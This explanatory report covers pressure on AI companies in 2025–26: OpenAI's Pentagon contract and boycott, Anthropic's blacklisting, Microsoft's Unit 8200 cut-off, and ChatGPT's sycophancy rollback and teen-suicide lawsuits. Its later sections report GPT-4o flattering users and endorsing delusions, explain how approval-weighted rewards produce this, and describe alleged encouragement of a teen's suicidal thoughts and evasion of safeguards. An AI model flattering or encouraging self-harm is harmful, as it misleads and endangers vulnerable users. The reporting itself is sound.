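It is unclear whether the two sides signed the March amendment. Axios reported at the time that they had agreed on the language but not formally signed it, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) repeated this on March 3. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that "our signed agreement" prohibited mass domestic surveillance. This is consistent with a signed amendment, but OpenAI had described the original contract the same way. The company did not give The Intercept the full contract, so outsiders could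 not check whether it included the sentence on purchased data.

Customers probably prompted the amendment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Michael during the backlash to rework the contract, and admitted to employees that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the official is right, the Pentagon gave up nothing it wanted, which would help explain why it agreed so quickly.

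### How many people left ChatGPT

The app research firm Sensor Tower measured the customer reaction. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. From that Saturday through Tuesday, March 3, they averaged 200 percent above the level of the previous 30 days. Other US measures also moved against ChatGPT and in favor of Claude. The table gives the change from the day before:

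| | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | Not given | +775% | +100% |

Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on January 28 to first on February 28, and was still first when Lee wrote in early March. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, and ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews.

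Sensor Tower reported that uninstalls rose 295 percent, to almost four times the previous day's number, but it did not publish the totals, so we don't know how many people deleted the app. If 10,000 people did so on Friday, about 39,500 did on Saturday, and if 100,000 did on Friday, 395,000 did on Saturday. Either Saturday total would be small for an app with hundreds of millions of users. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription or prevent people from using ChatGPT in a web browser.

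Sensor Tower's other figures suggest that most users stayed. ChatGPT's US daily users fell only 2 percent from the previous week. Some of Saturday's larger drop may reflect the weekend, when people do less work. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 percent on Monday.

Claude could top the download charts without ChatGPT losing many of its users, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost only about one user in 60.

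Still, leaving was easier than it had been for users of older services, partly because Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing another assistant's "memory", the details it has stored about a user. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

### The boycott through 2026

The QuitGPT campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, and on March 6 protesters displayed mock killer robots on Capitol Hill, but neither effort stopped the contract.

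In June ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users, but its share of the AI assistant market fell below half. A service can gain users and still lose market share if its rivals grow faster.

Competition probably explains much more of the lost share than the boycott does. A boycott big enough to cut ChatGPT's share substantially should also have slowed its growth noticeably, but the service kept adding users. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute at the time, also gained at the end of February, when its US downloads rose 9 percent, compared with a daily average of 2 percent over the previous month. Google signed its own classified contract in late April, so customers who switched to Gemini after that were choosing another Pentagon supplier.

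The boycott may have helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT. A few hundred thousand new users would be a large gain for Claude, the smaller app, and the publicity introduced it to new people. But Claude was already climbing the charts in February, so the dispute does not explain all of its later growth.

### What the Pentagon asked OpenAI to build

The boycott led to new contract wording, but the Pentagon could influence the models themselves. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes for the military. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of records through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four contracts provided for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity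 and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, and the companies would report back on what their models could do.

One record describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline to do what a user asks. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the phrase appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, in the section on what the company had to deliver.

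OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document was a draft the Pentagon had proposed, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the final contract left it out. The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. On February 6, OpenAI had also signed a paper accepting an expanded version of the contract with the same number.

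The records therefore don't show whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. The Pentagon did ask for it, since OpenAI said in its denial that the Pentagon had proposed the language. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

The Pentagon had legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An intelligence analyst studying a foreign weapons program would have similar trouble with a model that avoids the subject.

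Khlaaf was more worried, and thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The public version of ChatGPT has safeguards, and declined to rank targets for a drone strike when The Intercept asked it to. OpenAI says it did not give the Pentagon models with their guardrails turned off. Without seeing the contract or testing the military models, outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI went in meeting the Pentagon's request.

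Some product changes are better documented. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and Pentagon staff began using it in March 2025. Claude Gov's monitoring software scores how risky prompts seem but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI's February contract also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that direct operations. Customers who deleted the ChatGPT app had no comparable way to influence what engineers built.

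In June, Trump made further demands in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military relied on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. OpenAI had said publicly in February that it kept "full discretion" over its safety software and could update it. If officials apply the memorandum strictly, OpenAI may need permission for some of those updates.

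### Who accepted the clause, and who replaced Claude

By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Google had agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks. Of the four companies with prototype contracts, only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Before the crisis, the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for "all lawful uses" when negotiating to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, and OpenAI spent months weighing whether its employees would accept the deal (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*).

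The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately and gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Anthropic had written limits on military use into its terms, but it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

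By September Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the military's access to AI. Other companies took over the work, as they did after Google left Maven in 2018.

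Michael said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon already has models from several suppliers on its networks, so it can lose any one of them with less disruption, which makes a future refusal even less effective.

### Anthropic's court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, as did retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations.

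District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing its views on AI. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic just after the ban, telling it "we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The ruling struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and the order that barred contractors from dealing with the company.

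On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, applying a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it trained each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

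Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage and deception, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI, which has partly replaced Anthropic, says it could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but after this ruling it would have to consider whether the government would then treat it as a risk too.

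Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

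For now Anthropic remains barred from Pentagon systems, including those that contractors supply, but Lin's ruling lets other agencies buy from it. In August the government was discussing work with the company on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even a complete court victory would not bring back its military contracts, because both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

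## Microsoft and the Israeli military's surveillance data

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft shut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military, seven weeks after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere. Unlike Anthropic, which refused to loosen its terms for a government, Microsoft enforced its existing terms against a government customer that seemed to have broken them.

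### What the journalists reported

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on August 6, 2025. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, stored recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

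According to these sources, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls and sought help from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build a separate area for it within Azure. Several Israeli sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

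The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. Dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said the archive gave the army an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone without good reason. Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked about carrying out attacks.

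Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only 10 minutes. The Israeli military said it acted within international law to counter terrorism. After publication, it added that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

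### Why Microsoft acted when it did

Employees had been protesting for more than a year. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former staff against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, demonstrated outside the company's Build conference in May 2024. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the same event a year later. In July 2025, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI, but they held only $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company. That August, protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that activists also occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and that the company fired four employees.

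The protests and earlier press reports had already led to a review before August. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) cited concerns from employees and the public and said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding. After interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms of service.

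Microsoft changed its position quickly after the Guardian's story appeared. Nine days later it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". It cut off the services 50 days after publication. In a memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaching customers' privacy.

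The timing suggests that the report influenced Microsoft more than the protests did. About a year of protest had led to a review that cleared the customer, while the report named a unit, a type of data and a location, which Microsoft could check against its own billing records. But the two kinds of pressure overlapped. Leaks had set off Google's staff protests in 2018, and the reporters in this case also relied on people inside Microsoft, though it is not known whether any of them belonged to the campaign. Smith also told employees, "I know many of you care about this topic."

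European law gave Microsoft another reason to act. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict services or hand over data. Microsoft later worried that secretive military units had exposed it to legal and regulatory risks in Europe, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. A company storing the same recordings only in Israel would have faced less risk from regulators.

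The first review may have failed because it relied on the wrong people. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appeared to understand its military purpose. Microsoft learned none of this when it first asked. Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press (AP) story, adds that the AP had linked several Azure subscriptions to the unit before Microsoft announced its findings in May.

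### What Microsoft switched off

Smith wrote in his memo that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including one unit's use of certain cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, list the services or say what they were worth. He said that Microsoft would keep protecting Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* still listed software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation among the things the company provides to the ministry. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid complained that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

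Microsoft therefore restricted sales to one customer without changing Azure or its research. It has not announced a reversal in the 14 months since. It gave up more than the companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020. In 2023, it expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, although some of that might have come from services it did not disable.

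### Where the recordings went

The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). If so, the archive was already empty when Microsoft closed it in September. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* quotes unnamed military officials who say the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN that Microsoft's decision had not impaired the military's operations. Israeli officials had reason to play down the loss, but their account matches that of the Guardian's sources, who had no such motive.

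| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services | Microsoft confirmed this from its business records |
| The Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of military data | Leaked Microsoft documents |
| The data included calls recorded through mass surveillance | Unnamed sources; Microsoft never looked at the content |
| The military used the calls to plan airstrikes | Three unnamed Israeli intelligence sources |
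| The unit removed the data within days | Unnamed sources; military officials confirm only a backup |
| The unit planned to move the data to AWS | Unnamed sources; Microsoft mentions the plan only as "public reporting" |
| The data arrived at AWS | No public confirmation |

The speed is plausible. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 days, and several connections, an existing backup or a smaller archive would shorten that. The Israeli military was already an AWS customer and reportedly used Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, which makes the plan more believable but doesn't show where the phone calls are now.

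Other military work has also left Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that defense technology units have moved large parts of their systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for desktop software. The dispute is probably only one cause. Microsoft had earlier lost the tender for Project Nimbus to Amazon and Google, and Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that civilian ministries are also moving to those two companies.

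### What a cloud supplier would have to control

A customer can move recorded phone calls to another company's servers by copying the files, checking the copies and deleting the originals. Services that process the files are harder to replace. The military reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate the calls, so engineers would have to connect the archive to another supplier's tools and test the results. But Amazon and Google sell such tools, and a replacement would only need to work about as well as Azure's.

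Microsoft also took six weeks to act after it announced the second review, which gave the unit plenty of time to move its data off Azure. Freezing the account in August could have kept the files there, but Microsoft would have had to lock a customer out of its own data because of a newspaper article. Banks and hospitals that store their records on Azure might then have worried about losing access to theirs. Even an immediate freeze would have achieved little if the unit already had a second copy.

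A supplier's refusal can stop a customer only if the customer cannot get what it needs elsewhere. In this case, that was most plausibly storage capacity, since Sariel reportedly turned to Microsoft because military servers could not hold the whole archive. If all the large cloud companies had refused, the unit might have had to go back to recording only suspects. Yet one source familiar with the project said that buying servers and processors would have been much cheaper than using Azure, so a joint refusal might only have delayed the archive until a data center could be built.

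There was no joint refusal. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called Microsoft's decision a "wake-up call" to other suppliers. But Google and Amazon gave no substantive answer to EFF, which had asked how they were meeting their human rights promises in Israel, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

The two companies are also harder to reach through European law. According to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, they agreed under Nimbus to build data centers in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators, and the agreement governs how the state may use their servers. By exposing the archive in the Netherlands, the journalists may have caused it to be moved somewhere outsiders have less power over it. They could hardly have avoided this, because nobody could object to the archive without knowing about it.

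A supplier also has to know what it is storing. Microsoft promises not to read its customers' files, and neither Microsoft nor Covington read them during the investigation. There are good reasons to keep this promise, since it protects hospitals and dissidents as well as armies. But it means Microsoft can enforce its ban on mass surveillance only when a customer's bills look suspicious, an employee speaks up or someone outside the company leaks information.

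### The rules of June 2026

Microsoft published its final account of the investigation in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the data storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms of service, but did not say how the ministry responded. Microsoft then described five steps, some of which Covington had suggested.

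| Subject | What Microsoft promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| National security contracts | A more effective human rights review before signing | Which findings would stop a sale |
| Employees' security clearances outside the United States | A closer look at how it manages them | Which countries |
| Policies on acceptable use | Periodic reviews as conflicts or projects change | How often |
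| Guidance for employees | Better training on the policies and on when to raise questions | What the training will tell sales staff |
| Reporting concerns | A channel called "Trusted Technology Review", which accepts anonymous reports | Whether it will publish the outcomes |

The review before signing covers national security work in general, so it could affect how Microsoft sells to many armies and intelligence agencies besides Israel's. But Microsoft did not forbid any new uses or exclude any type of customer, and its terms already banned mass surveillance when Unit 8200 was storing data on Microsoft's servers. The new steps make it more likely that someone will question a customer's plans before a sale, and they give worried engineers a way to raise concerns without going to the press. They would do little against a customer that conceals its purpose with the help of local staff.

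An employee whom a foreign government has cleared to see its secrets may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing, and the clearance review might help with that. Changes in management may matter more than any of the five steps. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in 2026 after the company investigated whether the office had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, and several other managers reportedly left too. These departures give future managers a personal reason to ask what a military customer is storing, but the published account doesn't mention them.

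No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham and disrupted Microsoft's Build conference again that week (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). Human rights organizations had been more welcoming in 2025, but also wanted a wider response. Amnesty International (2025) asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. A joint letter in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) called on the company to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses by the military or other government bodies.

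Bet Levi (2025) wrote in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* that the cut-off called into question the Israeli army's dependence on American technology companies. In May 2025, in remarks carried by Fortune, Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco had said that it was new for a company to dictate terms to a government at war, and compared it to a tank manufacturer deciding what its tanks may be used for. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic a few months later. Israel had less need to threaten its supplier because it could move to another one.

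In a new test of whether Microsoft's approach has changed, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority on December 7, 2026, to investigate how the company processes Palestinians' personal data for an Israeli government app, as i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports. Palestinians need the app, Al Munasseq, to apply for permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups say permit holders must prove their return to the West Bank with a selfie and their location. They also say internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower show the app's core functions running on servers in the Netherlands. Amnesty's Security Lab examined the records and confirmed that key functions run there, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*.

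Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It also said it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud, for data protection reasons, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a separate complaint about the stored phone calls, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made to Ireland's regulator. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for some violations, and they can demand information that Microsoft chose not to look for in its own investigation.

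## Pressure from users and parents over ChatGPT and Character.AI

In 2025, OpenAI twice reversed a change to ChatGPT within days because users complained. In April, they objected that an update had made the chatbot flatter them. In August, others demanded the return of a model that critics considered too flattering. Meanwhile, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, and called for chatbots to be more careful with young people. Unlike the customers who left ChatGPT over its Pentagon contract, these users and parents objected to how the chatbots behaved.

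### How training on approval leads to flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them even when they are wrong. It can come from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

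A model can learn to flatter users if its training gives too much weight to their approval, even if no engineer wanted it to. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. With invented numbers, a frank answer might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If approval makes up a fifth of the total score and accuracy the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and the model learns to flatter.

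### The April 2025 rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

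OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' verdict. Customer approval, which had helped cause the problem, also helped hide it. A thumbs-up shows that someone enjoyed an answer, but not whether following the advice helped them. The public complaints were more useful because people explained what was wrong.

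OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch checks had not included their work. In this case, pressure led the company to apply existing research to its product more than to start new research.

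GPT-5, the next major model, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. The article welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

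### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, and most users lost access to the older model. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes one who had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it had not.

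OpenAI's Sam Altman relented the next day, saying in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer it. Free users did not regain access. Altman also blamed some of the complaints about quality on a fault in the software that chose which model answered each question. Subscribers could soon switch GPT-4o back on in their settings, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of its traits, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

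OpenAI could easily bring back GPT-4o because it still had the model, and the people it most needed to satisfy were paying customers who were canceling or threatening to leave. But in late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-conversation when users turned to "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it just when they wanted that support.

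OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The concession had lasted about six months. That figure of 0.1 percent understates demand because free users could not choose the model. It could also represent several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would stay available and how much notice users would get.

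OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could not copy it exactly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI still offered developers a version from November 2024 but withdrew the later one that ChatGPT had used.

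### The case for keeping it and the case against

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 #keep4o posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Many also objected to having no choice, because they thought that as adults, and often paying customers, they should decide which model suited them.

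The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users wanted. But Wu found similar reasons in a much larger set of 61,846 posts written between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for people who have built habits around the older one. A company could accommodate these users by giving longer notice, even if it had good reasons to retire the model.

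OpenAI argued that GPT-5 was safer because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. A lonely person may value a chatbot that always agrees and still be worse off for using it. Strong attachment therefore doesn't settle the argument, since users took it as evidence of GPT-4o's value while critics thought it showed dependence.

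In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a minor who self-harms, and ran each five times with GPT-4o, an intermediate model and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Another AI system scored the replies from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
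|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini showed nearly equal empathy, but GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger. Early in the conversation with the self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing a crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more willing to give advice that should come from professionals, especially about panic attacks. Keeman and Keeman think users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

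The evidence does not fully support that explanation. Each test conversation used ten scripted user messages, whereas many of the protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months. They may have missed its humor, its familiar phrasing or the way it remembered them, none of which the test measured. The more important finding for safety is that the newer model was better at recognizing crises.

### The parents' lawsuits and testimony

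Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to his death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the founders had just returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal.

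In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The companies had argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage. Her ruling meant that families could demand documents and question executives. Garcia and the companies later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both claims may be accurate, but they also show that the safeguards could fail over a long series of conversations with a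 determined teenager.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified on September 16, 2025 to a US Senate subcommittee, where parents could describe the chat logs without waiting for a trial. Five days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

### What the companies changed for teenagers

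OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects a possible risk of self-harm. The controls work only if the teenager accepts the link and stays logged in.

OpenAI also built an age prediction system, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is active. ChatGPT applies stricter rules to users the system classifies as minors, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age. OpenAI began the main rollout in January 2026.

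Age prediction lets OpenAI respond both to critics who want ChatGPT to be stricter and to those who want it to be less restrictive. In October 2025, two weeks after the parental controls came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many others (quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*). When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and to keep working toward a version for adults. To relax the rules for adults while keeping them strict for teenagers, OpenAI must be able to tell the two apart.

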